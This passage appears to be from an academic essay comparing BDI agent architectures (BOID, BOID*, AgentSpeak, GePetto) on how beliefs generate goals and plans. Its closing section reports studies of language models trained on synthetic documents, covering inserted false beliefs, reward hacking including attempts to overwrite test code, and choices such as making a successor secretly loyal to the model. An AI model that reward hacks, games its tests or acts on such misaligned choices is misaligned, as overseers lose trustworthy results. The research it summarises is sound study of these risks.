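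In another of their examples, Alice wants to visit John, and she usually brings him chocolates when she visits. Conversion gives her a desire to bring him chocolates. This sounds right because she chooses to bring them. But if she usually gets stuck in traffic on the way, the same mechanism gives her a desire to get stuck in traffic.

A designer can choose which attitudes allow conversion, but can't restrict conversion to suitable belief rules. By definition, conversion can use any belief rule that has a condition, as long as the condition doesn't refer to a goal or another such attitude, so it can use the patient's belief that fillings hurt.

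Governatori and colleagues say that rankings between rules prevent the counterintuitive results. Suppose the patient may also have a rule that gives her the goal of avoiding pain. Under their definitions, her goals then depend on how this rule ranks against her belief rule:

| Rule against pain | Her goals |
|---|---|
| She has none | filling, pain |
| It ranks below the belief rule | filling, pain |
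| Neither ranks above the other | filling |
| It ranks above the belief rule | filling, no pain |

Only the third row gives the expected result. In the first row, pain becomes a goal merely because the patient doesn't mind it. In the last row, she has two goals that she believes she can't achieve together.

Governatori and colleagues' own example of a ranking has the same weakness. A man wants to go to Rome in August for his parents' anniversary, although he normally avoids Italy in August because of the heat. The belief rule "if I go to Rome, I go to Italy" ranks above his aversion, so he has the goal of going to Italy. Reversing the ranking would give him the goals of going to Rome and not going to Italy. No ranking of his motives should produce that combination, because Rome is in Italy regardless of his aversion.

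They also partly accept the conclusion about the dentist. They say that someone who goes to the dentist knowing that pain is a "necessary way" to get better intends to suffer some pain. But the pain of a filling isn't a means to anything, because the filling would repair the tooth just as well if it didn't hurt.

Conversion applies to obligations too, and the results are worse. Suppose a nurse ought to vaccinate a child and believes that vaccinations hurt. By conversion, the nurse ought to hurt the child. A nurse who gave a painless injection would then have violated an obligation.

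Part of the reason for using conversion may be that the patient's goals don't affect her beliefs. To conclude from her belief rule that she will be in pain, she must believe that she will have the filling. Wanting or intending to have it isn't enough. Unless a designer adds a rule from intending something to believing that it will happen, the pain can appear among her conclusions only as something she desires or intends.

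### What a belief rule means in BOID

BOID's designers interpret a belief rule "if *a*, then *b*" as saying that *b* is a goal if *a* is. But their agent removes whatever it concluded from belief rules before it settles on its goals. If "goal" means the same thing in both places, the agent deletes the goals that the rule was supposed to produce.

The two can be reconciled if "goal" has a broad sense in the first place and a narrow one in the second. A broad goal is any part of the outcome that the agent has settled on, much as Cohen and Levesque's patient "prefers" to be in pain, while a narrow goal is something the agent has selected to bring about. The removal step would then pick out the narrow goals from the broad ones. However, it is simpler to read the belief rule as a prediction that if *a* comes about, *b* will too.

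Broersen and colleagues' 2005 paper recommends the identity rule only for beliefs, but it also describes all four of BOID's components as returning their input along with anything they add. If every component does this, the agent has to track where each conclusion originally came from, because the desire component will return "pain" as soon as the belief component has passed it on.

The prediction reading also fits the examples better. If *b* is a goal in the narrow sense, the agent should have some reason to take steps to bring *b* about. The patient has no reason to take steps to be in pain, and Strategic Bomber has no reason to make sure the children die. The traveller has a reason to take steps to get into Spain, but only because she has to enter Spain to reach Madrid.

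The rule "if *a*, then *b*" doesn't distinguish between an effect of *a* and something that *a* requires. An agent can discover that it has to enter Spain by reasoning backwards from its goal of reaching Madrid, so it doesn't need a rule that turns every consequence into a goal. The traveller should also lose interest in Spain if she cancels her trip to Madrid. If going to Spain were a separate goal, she might fly to Barcelona instead.

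So BOID is right to remove predictions from the goals, but it should do this only after applying all the rules it can. Suppose the patient has a desire rule "if I am in pain, I take a painkiller". Her belief rule adds "pain" to her conclusions, and the desire rule then adds "takes a painkiller". When BOID removes the predictions, it removes "pain" but keeps "takes a painkiller" as a goal. If it had removed "pain" earlier, the desire rule would not have applied, and she would not have had the goal of taking a painkiller.

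### Pursuing, weighing and planning around a consequence

A consequence can affect what an agent does without being a goal. Rao and Georgeff make this point about their patient, who doesn't pursue the pain of a filling but can use her belief about it to decide to take a strong analgesic to the dentist. She might also weigh the pain against the filling and decide that a purely cosmetic one isn't worth it.

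An agent can plan around a consequence without weighing it. Once Strategic Bomber has decided to attack, he may have stopped weighing the deaths, but he can still choose to attack at night, when the school is empty. Someone who has no choice about having an operation has nothing to weigh, but can still arrange a lift home.

Bratman's account of planning explains part of this. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, an agent's intentions and beliefs filter the options it considers, because the agent should be able to do everything it intends if its beliefs are true. A patient who expects a numb mouth all afternoon therefore won't agree to give a speech at three. But the filter shouldn't exclude an option that would change the belief. Even if the patient expects to be in pain tonight, she can still plan a comfortable evening if she can take something for the pain.

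The formalisms differ in how well they can represent each role:

| | Pursuing | Weighing against the goal | Planning around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | as an intention, though this includes side effects that the agent never stops expecting | only through which worlds the agent prefers, which the logic takes as given | yes, because the consequence is part of every preferred world |
| Rao and Georgeff | as a goal or intention | no, because the logic doesn't cover how agents form intentions | yes, using beliefs |
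| Broersen and colleagues | only if a desire, obligation or intention rule leads to it | only through a separate method for settling conflicts | yes, because other components receive it as input |
| Governatori and colleagues | yes, but conversion adds consequences that the agent doesn't pursue | by ranking rules | only if it is a converted attitude, or if the agent expects to do what it intends |

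Weighing is the hardest role for all of them. A ranking can put avoiding pain above or below having a filling, but it can't express the view that a filling is worth a minute of pain but not a month, unless the designer writes separate rules for different amounts of pain. Governatori and colleagues let an agent list alternatives in order of preference. For example, Alice would most like to visit John, then her parents, then watch a film at home, and she intends to visit her parents if she believes John is away. But her belief that John is away rules out visiting him altogether, whereas a long drive might only count against the visit to some degree.

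An agent that assigns numerical values to outcomes can easily take a believed consequence of its goal into account without making that consequence a goal. Suppose a dental patient values a filling at 10, a minute of pain at −2 and a month of pain at −15. A filling with a minute of pain is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she should have it, and one with a month of pain is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she shouldn't. A free painkiller that prevented the minute of pain would raise the total from 8 to 10, so she has a reason to take it. The pain affects both decisions, but she never has a reason to seek it.

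The same calculation distinguishes the two bombers. If the children leave the school before the attack, the outcome is worse by Terror Bomber's values, because their deaths were his means of winning. By Strategic Bomber's values, the outcome is better if he cares about the children and no different if he doesn't. A Strategic Bomber who doesn't care about them still isn't aiming to kill them, but he has no reason to wait an hour for them to go home, even if waiting had no downside for him.

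## Deriving goals and deriving action sequences

A belief rule such as "if I have a filling, it hurts" runs forwards, from something the agent may do to a result it expects. To find an action that will bring about a chosen result, the agent has to use its belief rules backwards. BOID's designers assigned these two kinds of reasoning to separate stages. In the version that Broersen and colleagues described in 2005, a goal-generation component turns observations into goals, and a plan-generation component turns those goals into plans or actions.

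In goal generation, an agent applies its rules forwards from its observations, then removes its predictions. This is how the social agent in Washington adopted the goal of a cheap room. Plan generation uses abduction, which applies a rule backwards, from its conclusion to a condition that would bring the conclusion about.

The 2002 paper with the ice cream example contains a very small case that needs both stages. The agent controls a proposition *a*, meaning that it can make *a* true by acting, but it doesn't control another proposition, *p*. It believes that *a* brings *p* about, and it desires *p*. For example, *a* could be "the heater is on" and *p* "the room is warm". The agent then reasons as follows:

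1. It has made no observations, so only the desire rule applies, since that rule has no condition. The agent adds "the room is warm", which becomes its goal.
2. It can't make the room warm directly, so it looks for a belief rule with "the room is warm" as its conclusion. It finds "if the heater is on, the room is warm".
3. It can turn on the heater, so it stops searching and does that.

The paper labels the desire rule as a belief rule, evidently by mistake. An agent that held this rule as a belief would predict a warm room, remove that prediction from its goals and leave the heater off.

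The agent can use the same belief rule in the first stage too. If it intends to turn on the heater to dry some clothes, it can reason forwards with the rule and predict that the room will be warm. If it wants a warm room, it can reason backwards to turning on the heater. The rule doesn't supply a motive in either direction. Without the desire for warmth, the agent would have nothing to reason back from, however much it knew about heaters.

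Abduction is an unreliable way to find out what is true. Pandžić and colleagues give the example of the rule that birds fly. Someone who sees an animal flying could use the rule backwards and guess that it is a bird, though it might be a bat. A planning agent avoids this risk because it doesn't conclude that the heater is already on. But the rule it uses may not describe a cause. A farm robot that wants rain and believes "if the barometer falls, it rains" might decide to turn the needle by hand. The robot can control the needle, so checking for control doesn't prevent the mistake. Like Thomason's agent that moved a block to affect the past, the robot needs to know which of its beliefs describe what its actions cause.

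### Why an agent might choose its goals first

An agent that faces *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations to compare. With 20 choices there are 1,048,576, and without a goal the agent would have to predict the outcome of each one. An agent whose goal is a warm room can work backward from that goal and consider only the choices that some rule connects with warmth. A backward search can also branch at every step, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce the search, but most of an agent's possible actions are irrelevant to any particular goal.

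Choosing goals first also lets someone inspect them before the agent acts. The owner of a household robot can judge the goal "the room is warm" more easily than a long list of movements. A designer can also replace the component that derives goals or the one that derives action sequences without rebuilding the other, as long as the new component gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

Hulstijn and van der Torre (2004) also separate the two kinds of reasoning, deriving goals from desires by forward reasoning and plans from goals by backward reasoning. They accept Amgoud's claim that conflicts between plans differ fundamentally from conflicts between default rules. For example, posting a parcel and meeting a train are compatible goals, but an agent with one car may be unable to do both at three o'clock. A component that only checks whether goals contradict each other will not detect this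 conflict, so the agent also needs a way to compare its plans.

### When a plan undermines its goal

An agent that passes only a list of goals to its planner loses information. Suppose an agent has a job, some money and these rules:

1. Desire rule: the agent is at the beach.
2. Belief rule: if the agent quits its job, it is at the beach.
3. Belief rule: if the agent quits its job, it is poor.
4. Desire rule: if the agent is poor, it works.

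During goal generation only rule 1 applies, so the agent's goal is to be at the beach. During plan generation it reasons backwards from that goal using rule 2 and decides to quit its job. It goes to the beach and becomes poor. Rule 4 then gives it a desire to work, so it leaves the beach to look for a job. Once it has a job and is no longer poor, rule 1 leads it to quit again.

Both stages worked correctly with the information they had. Goal generation had access to all the agent's motives, but not to the fact that reaching the beach would mean quitting, which only planning revealed. Plan generation had access to the belief that quitting leads to poverty, but it received only the goal of being at the beach, not the desire that poverty would trigger. Inspecting the goal wouldn't have helped, since there is nothing wrong with wanting to be at the beach.

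This agent runs its two stages in sequence. Broersen and colleagues' diagram suggests that order, but they say they don't restrict themselves to it. A designer could add feedback, so that the agent passes each plan back to goal generation before acting on it. Goal generation would then start again from "the agent quits its job", and the rules would add the beach, poverty and a desire to work. The agent would discover the problem while it still had its job. It could then compare the beach with the work, or look for another plan, such as taking a day off.

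Feedback from planning to goal generation may put the agent in a loop. If it rejects the plan to quit, it no longer expects to be poor, so rule 4 stops applying and the desire to work disappears. No desire then conflicts with going to the beach, so the agent plans to quit again. The agent can avoid this by remembering which plans it has rejected and why, or by completing each alternative and comparing the results, as a BOID agent does with Al's promises to Bob and Chris. Either way, it has to run goal generation again for every plan it seriously considers.

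Wassel and Thomason handle the problem with a third step. Desires and opportunities produce provisional goals, planning produces ways of achieving them, and the agent then evaluates the plans before adopting any as an intention. The agent could weigh poverty against the beach during this evaluation, provided that it considered desires it doesn't have yet but would have if it carried out the plan.

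They also show how a failed plan can produce a new desire. In their example, a traveller without toothpaste plans backwards from having toothpaste to buying it in a drugstore, and then to knowing where a drugstore is. The traveller roughly estimates how feasible each precondition is, continues planning if it is feasible enough, and otherwise stops and lists it as an obstacle. The traveller doesn't know where a drugstore is and has no time to find out, so the plan fails.

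The obstacle then gives the traveller a desire to know where a drugstore is. Walking past one satisfies this desire, and the traveller resumes the old plan. A strictly sequential agent would have no reason to connect the drugstore with the failed plan. The new desire also depends on the old one. It can't outrank anything that outranks the old desire, and it lapses if the old desire does. So a belief about what is missing has produced a new desire, but only to help satisfy one the traveller already had.

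### Plan rules in agent languages

Most agent programming languages avoid searching for plans by giving the agent a library of ready-made ones, as the Procedural Reasoning System did in the 1980s. AgentSpeak, which Rao published in 1996, is one of the best known of these languages. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, write its plan rules in the form

*e* : *ψ* ← *P*,

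where *e* is an event, *ψ* is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and *P* is a plan. For example, a robot might have one rule for cleaning a room if there is a vacuum cleaner in the cupboard and another for cleaning it if there is only a broom. Its belief about the cupboard decides how it cleans, but doesn't give it a reason to clean.

The event that triggers the rule may be a request to clean the room or the news that the room is dirty. In the second case, the rule takes the robot straight from a belief to a plan, without representing a clean room as its goal. The programmer has combined a desire rule and a planner in a single line. According to *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of the field, one class of agent languages assumes that an agent has accomplished its goal once it has carried out the whole plan. A robot like this may report success when the room is still dirty, or keep sweeping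 after someone else has cleaned it.

Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, draws the line between goals and plans more clearly. Besides a plan library, it has a motivation library, whose rules go from a belief to a goal. In their example, if a robot believes that the room is dirty and that it isn't busy, it may adopt a goal with three parts:

- the state it wants, which is that the room isn't dirty
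- a task to carry out, which is cleaning
- a condition for giving up, which is that it has other work.

If the robot finishes cleaning and the room is still dirty, it tries again. If the room becomes clean before the robot finishes, the goal succeeds immediately. The robot adopts the goal only if its library contains a relevant plan, so its available plans limit which goals it can adopt.

Stating the goal separately also helps when a plan fails. Sardina and Padgham describe a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that the shop has sold out but still has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on quenching its thirst, and an agent in an earlier version of their language might wait indefinitely for more soda. In CANPLAN2, the agent drops the goal of buying soda and buys water, because it wanted the soda only to quench its thirst.

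2APL, another agent language, has rules that pair a goal and a belief condition with a plan. *Generalised BDI Planning* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren, 2025) lists it among the languages with declarative goals, which describe a state to reach rather than a task to perform. Its goal-plan rules apply only once the agent has a goal, so the belief condition selects a plan, much like the cupboard in the cleaning example, and can't be the source of the goal.

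*Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) presents a language that leaves more of the design to the programmer. It has separate instructions for observing, generating sets of goals, selecting goals, generating plans and carrying them out. The programmer decides how the agent deliberates by combining these instructions.

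### Planning before acting or along the way

A plan in an agent's library may include a subgoal that needs its own plan. Van Riemsdijk and Dastani's *Plan Generation and Plan Execution in Agent Programming* gives the example of an agent that plans to take the bus into town, get a birthday cake and eat it. Taking the bus and eating the cake are basic actions, but getting the cake is a subgoal. The agent can choose a plan for getting the cake before it leaves, or it can get on the bus and choose one when it reaches that step. Procedural Reasoning System agents wait until they reach the step, which interleaves planning with action.

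To describe the first option, van Riemsdijk and Dastani adapt the idea of an extension so that it applies to plans. Their rules specify which plan serves which goal. The agent starts with its current set of plans and applies a rule to add a plan for one of its goals or fill a gap in an existing plan. It may add the result only if the result is coherent with the plans already in the set. When the agent can apply no more rules, the set is an extension, and the agent carries out the complete plans in it.

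Suppose the agent with the cake plan has £20 and a cake costs £10. The agent also has the goal of buying a present, and its only plan for that goal costs £15. It can't afford both, so filling the gap in the cake plan first prevents it from adding the plan for the present, while adding the plan for the present first leaves the cake plan incomplete. The agent therefore has two extensions, one for each purchase, and can choose between them before it leaves home. An agent that plans along the way might buy the present and only then find that the remaining £5 isn't enough for the cake.

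Van Riemsdijk and Dastani prove that for every complete plan in an extension, the interleaving agent has a plan whose execution leads to the same final beliefs. With a single plan, the interleaving agent can therefore do anything the advance planner can. The advance planner is more restricted only in which plans it will pursue together.

The theorem doesn't show that planning in advance is better, because it leaves out the main reason for waiting. Sardina and Padgham explain that agents in the Procedural Reasoning System tradition choose as late as possible so that they can respond to changes in their surroundings. In the theorem's model, only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, so the baker never closes unexpectedly. The agent also has only one rule for each goal, so it never has another plan to switch to. But waiting can be worse when an agent can't undo its mistakes. For example,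 an interleaving agent that wants to be at the beach might quit its job before working out how to get there.

### Replacing the plan library with a planner

An agent with a plan library can follow only the plans its designer wrote in advance. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that agents relied on these libraries because planning programs were too slow, and that speed is now less of a problem. Their agent, GePetto, has no library. Its designer describes what each action requires and changes, and a planner works out which actions to take.

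The designer also has to write the agent's desires, each of which pairs a state to achieve with an optional condition on the agent's beliefs. The agent then selects its intentions in three steps:

1. It keeps a desire only if it believes that the condition holds and that it hasn't achieved the desired state yet.
2. Of these, it keeps the desires that some plan could achieve. It can run a planner to find out, or use a quicker estimate that rules out only impossible ones.
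3. It looks for a group of the remaining desires that it can achieve with a single generalised plan, and these become its intentions.

A generalised plan is a program that solves several similar problems. For example, the plan might be to fetch each package in turn, pack it and take it to its destination. The agent turns the plan into a specific sequence of actions only when it is about to act, so trying again after a failure takes little extra work. A desire can't become an intention until the planner has found a way to achieve it, so goal generation and planning are not fully separate in this agent.

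Meneguzzi and colleagues compared GePetto with an agent that had the same desires and action descriptions but used a classical planner to make a separate plan for each desire. In a simulated warehouse with 15 locations, they gave the agents between 5 and 25 desires about where to deliver packages. Nothing went wrong during these runs. GePetto called its planner once for each set of desires rather than once for each desire, and spent much less time reasoning overall than the other agent.

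Their second simulation was a factory with ten machines, in which each block needed work from three machines chosen at random. At every step there was a 20 per cent chance that a machine would break down for six steps. GePetto again made fewer calls and took less time, but only because the researchers had generated a plan sketch (a partly written program for the planner to complete) in advance. Without the sketch, producing a generalised plan took orders of magnitude longer than making ordinary plans one at a time.

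The factory result therefore supports combining a planner with prepared material more than it supports planning without such material. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that the sketch bridges the speed gap between planners and plan libraries, but their experiments didn't include an agent with a plan library.

GePetto gets its desires in the same way as agents with plan libraries. Its designer paired the belief that a block has arrived on the feed belt with the desire to have it processed, so the belief triggers the desire. The planner only works out the sequence of actions, which the designer would otherwise have to write.

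A better planner doesn't solve the beach problem either. While the agent has a job and some money, the first step removes its desire to work if poor as irrelevant. The planner then finds that quitting leads to the beach, and the agent adopts the plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that a planner checks only whether a plan achieves the stated goal, which they count as an advantage because the agent doesn't have to intend the side effects. But it also means that planning doesn't reveal that the plan will make the agent poor. GePetto also reconsiders its desires only when it has no intentions left, so an urgent desire that arises while it is carrying out a plan has to wait.

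### Triggers and purposes in BOID*

Pandžić and colleagues trace some of BOID's problems to the way it represents motives. In a BOID rule such as "if a child is drowning, help", an observation triggers an action. But people also act to achieve a purpose in the future. BOID represents both kinds of motive as rules that run forwards, so it doesn't record when one conclusion is the purpose of another.

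Their example is an agent that wants dinner and has worked out how to get it. Their revised architecture, BOID*, adds backward rules, which have the form "in order to *a*, do *b*". The two versions of the agent have these rules:

| BOID | BOID* |
|---|---|
| Desire: have dinner | Desire: have dinner, for no further purpose |
| Intention: go to the supermarket | Desire: in order to have dinner, buy pasta |
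| Intention: if at the supermarket, buy pasta | Intention: in order to buy pasta, go to the supermarket |
| Intention: if it has bought pasta, have dinner | |

In the first column, the rules for having dinner and going to the supermarket have the same form, with no conditions, so nothing shows that the agent is going to the supermarket because it wants dinner. In the second column, the agent starts from the goal of having dinner and works back to going to the supermarket.

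In BOID*, all desire and obligation rules run backwards. Belief and intention rules can run in either direction, because an intention comes from a purpose and must also fit the situation in which the agent acts. The architecture therefore produces two kinds of extension.

A goal-generation extension contains what the agent concludes by working forwards from its observations. The agent uses only its forward belief and intention rules at this stage, so desires and obligations affect the result only if the agent has already turned them into intentions.

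A goal-deliberation extension contains a chain of reasoning that must start from a desire, obligation or intention and run backwards until no further backward rule applies. The chain may end in beliefs about what the plan requires, for example that the agent can have decaf only if there is some. The agent rejects a chain if it firmly believes that one of these requirements is false, meaning that this belief appears in every extension it can reach from its observations using belief rules alone. If chains compete, the agent chooses between them using the priorities of their rules.

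The agent then revises its intentions. In the pasta example, it has no forward intention rules at first, so its first goal-generation extension contains no choices. Deliberation produces a single chain, from dinner to buying pasta to going to the supermarket. From this chain, the agent adds three forward intention rules:

1. Go to the supermarket.
2. If at the supermarket, buy pasta.
3. If it has bought pasta, have dinner.

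When the agent next generates its goals, it applies these rules in order and gets the extension {supermarket, buys pasta, dinner}. So deliberation works backwards from what the agent wants, and the new intentions lead forwards to the same result. BOID* also explains the change in direction of fit by giving the agent a separate step that starts from what it wants the world to be like.

If a chain ends in a requirement that the agent can't confirm, the agent forms a conditional intention, such as "if there is decaf, have some". If it firmly believes that the requirement can't be met, it may form an intention not to try. It also discards old intentions that have become impossible and lowers the priority of those that conflict with more important ones.

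### The promise and the drowning child

The agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch already has the intention "if I promised, meet my friend" when it comes across the drowning child. Its first goal-generation extension therefore still contains the lunch. It then deliberates from two purposes:

| Purpose | Action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| not to break promises | meet the friend | the agent made a promise |
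| to save a life | help the child | a child is drowning |

The agent ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so only the second chain produces an extension. The agent can't do both, so the extension also implies that it doesn't meet its friend. The agent adds the intention "if a child is drowning, help" and gives its intention to have lunch a priority of 0.

The formal definition of goal generation needs a small correction because it has the agent apply the rule with the lowest number first, so a priority of 0 would put lunch ahead of the child. The example works only if higher numbers come first, as they do when Pandžić and colleagues rank saving a life above keeping promises.

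Pandžić and colleagues claim that BOID* makes the reasoning behind the agent's choice explicit, and to some extent it does. Unlike a BOID agent, a BOID* agent helps because a life matters more than a promise, and the same ranking would apply if it had to call an ambulance. But the designer still supplies that ranking as a number, so the agent can give a reason for its action but not for its values. They plan to replace priorities with rules about when one kind of motive matters more than another.

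### What the backward rules repair and what they cost

BOID* prevents the wishful thinking in Thomason's café example, because a wish for decaf leads only to the requirement that decaf be available, not to the belief that it is. It also prevents side effects from becoming goals. A patient who reasons back from the goal of healthy teeth derives the goal of seeing a dentist but not the goal of feeling pain, since pain isn't a means to healthy teeth or a requirement for them.

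BOID* may even help the agent that wants to be at the beach. It has no forward desire rules, so the designer has to replace "if the agent is poor, it works" with the purpose of not being poor and the rule "in order not to be poor, work". The agent then has this purpose before it becomes poor. Deliberation produces one chain that leads to quitting and another that leads to working, and the agent has to choose between them while it still has its job.

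However, this solution depends on the chain that leads to work. If the agent had the purpose of not being poor but no rule for achieving it, deliberation might not reveal a conflict. The belief that quitting makes the agent poor is a forward rule, and deliberation uses only backward rules. Neither chain would contradict the other unless the designer had built into the logic that the agent can't both quit and avoid poverty. The feature that keeps the patient from aiming at pain also keeps the agent from noticing, while it deliberates, that quitting will make it poor.

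The separation between triggers and purposes isn't complete either. In the lunch example, the agent has a backward belief rule that amounts to "I can meet my friend only if I promised to", which is false because people often meet friends without promising to. The promise actually triggers the obligation, but the designers have rewritten it as a requirement to fit a backward rule.

An agent should wait for some requirements to be met and bring about others itself. BOID* distinguishes them by the label on the rule. After a chain reaches a requirement through a belief rule, only more belief rules can follow, so the agent never looks for an action that would satisfy the requirement. This helps in the case of the drowning child, because an agent that treated every requirement as a subgoal might push someone into the water to save them. But an agent with the belief rule "I can drive to the supermarket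 only if the car has petrol" will wait for the car to have petrol without buying any. To make it buy some, the designer has to write an intention or desire rule instead, and so decide in advance what the agent should try to change.

A more serious problem is that BOID*'s definition, read literally, ranks all of an agent's purposes against each other, even those that don't conflict. Suppose one agent has the rules from both examples and ranks saving lives above having dinner. Its only deliberation extension is then the one about the drowning child, unless it firmly believes that no child is drowning. It forms the intention to help if one is, but never plans to go to the supermarket. Pandžić and colleagues presumably want the ranking to matter only when purposes conflict, but they would have to add that condition.

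BOID*'s revision rules don't make full use of the link between an action and its purpose either. The agent drops an intention only if it becomes impossible or conflicts with something more important. If the agent stops wanting dinner, neither happens, so it still intends to go to the supermarket. By contrast, Wassel and Thomason's traveller loses interest in drugstores as soon as the original desire is gone. BOID* also doesn't check whether the agent has already achieved its purpose, whereas GePetto checks this first.

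Pandžić and colleagues support the design with worked examples and leave implementation to future work, so it is unclear how it would perform with many rules. The repairs it needs don't look especially difficult. The agent could compare only conflicting purposes, record what each intention is for, and run its belief rules forwards from a proposed plan before adopting it. This last step would add the feedback that the beach agent lacked.

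BOID* also comes closer than BOID to a Humean account of the ice cream example. In BOID, the advertisement triggers a desire that wasn't among the agent's conclusions before. In BOID*, the agent has the purpose of eating ice cream all along, and deliberation turns it into the intention "if ice cream is available, eat some". When the agent comes to believe that ice cream is available, it learns only that it can act. Every chain has to begin with a desire, obligation or intention, so a belief can't start one. But this is a rule of the architecture, and Pandžić and colleagues justify it by the difference in direction of fit, the premise that Humeans and their opponents dispute.

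## Agents whose beliefs and goals are learned

In BOID*, anyone can read the labels on the rules to check that no chain of reasoning starts from a belief. A language model, a program that learns to predict text and then generates it, has no labelled rules. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of documents (pretraining), then use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant (post-training). Both stages adjust the same numbers, called weights. The model has no separate store for beliefs or for desires, and a single document can change both what it treats as true and what it tends to do.

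We can study how a model's behaviour changes when its information changes. On a behavioural definition, a belief has generated a goal if training the model only on new factual statements changes what it pursues across situations.

The phrase "only factual statements" excludes examples of the new behaviour and rewards for it. "Across situations" helps to distinguish a new goal from a new way of reaching an old one. If a delivery robot learns that a bridge has closed, it will take another road, but it is still trying to reach the same address. Suppose instead that a model learns from news articles that a river is badly polluted. If it then starts to favour cleaner factories whenever it chooses suppliers, without being asked to consider pollution, it seems to have acquired a goal.

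There are at least three possible explanations for a result like this:

- **Motivation:** the new information moves the system by itself.
- **Triggering:** the information activates a disposition that the system already had, as a belief activates a desire rule.
- **Imitation:** the documents describe a character, and the system behaves like that character.

### Whether inserted facts act as beliefs

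The definition is useful only if training on factual statements gives a model something like beliefs. Researchers usually try to instill such beliefs by synthetic document finetuning. They have one language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and memos that treat some claim as true, then train another model to predict that text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to insert 24 false facts, one at a time, into the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, and asked it about safety in commercial kitchens without mentioning the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

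The inserted facts generally affected the model's work, and the model generally held on to them when challenged. Facts that the researchers only stated in the prompt also affected its work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in a model specially trained to accept facts from its prompt.

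Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. So a model can act on a claim in one situation and reject it in another, which complicates any test across situations.

In the cake example, the model's beliefs changed but its goals apparently did not. It wrote code with the wrong temperature because it was still trying to give the user a working oven.

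### Documents about how AI systems behave

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether documents about an AI system's behaviour make it behave that way. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In one set Claude never reward hacks, and in the other it does so whenever it can.

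They then gave the models tasks that made reward hacking tempting, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. The table shows how often two of the most capable models reward hacked.

| Model | Before the documents | After "never" documents | After "always" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The effect varied between models. The "always" documents produced no increase in one other model, and the "never" documents produced no decrease in another. More serious behaviour remained rare. After minimal further training, a Haiku model with the "always" documents tried to overwrite the code testing its answers in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without them. Post-training like that of a commercial model removed this difference and left only small differences in milder reward hacking.

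This was not a clean test of whether facts can produce goals, because the documents mixed two kinds of claim. Some described Claude's character, such as the claim that it aims above all to maximise its reward. Others described its surroundings, such as the claim that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. A model could respond to the first kind by imitating the character described, and to the second by using the information to pursue reward.

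Training on the "never" documents increased the share of XL's responses that contained reasoning about how to maximise reward from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent, even though these documents describe a Claude that cares above all about what users intend. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents also present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. The increase suggests that imitation does not fully explain XL's behaviour, since a model that only copied the character would not need to reason about reward. However, training on millions of words about reward might make any model mention it more often.

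The documents also affected later learning. Hu and colleagues took post-trained models that reasoned very little about reward and trained them further, rewarding both honest solutions and reward hacks. All the models began to reward hack more, but those earlier trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had apparently left a tendency that did not show until further training reinforced it. Hu and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

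Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about AI behaviour to the pretraining data. They trained four small models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the system takes the aligned action, roughly the one its developers would want, and in the other's it takes the misaligned action.

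The researchers then asked the models 4,174 two-option questions. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
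| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even on topics they didn't cover, whereas those about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over to other topics. The obvious explanation is that the model imitated the AI in them. The documents describe what AI systems do, the prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant, and Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring how the model predicts such an assistant will behave. The documents also give the AI's reasons for its choice, so the model might have learned from those too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the example.

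Imitation explains the results after post-training less well. The model trained on documents about aligned AI still did best. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

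OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. None of the three received safety training, but all then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers.

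On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, alignment scores with either kind of document were at least as good as with none. In tests where the model had to use tools to carry out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

So the documents did not reliably change what this model pursued across situations. The chat results are also hard to explain by imitation, because descriptions of opposite characters had similar effects. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. If so, the documents may have triggered dispositions it already had, whichever character they described.

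### Documents about what a grader rewards

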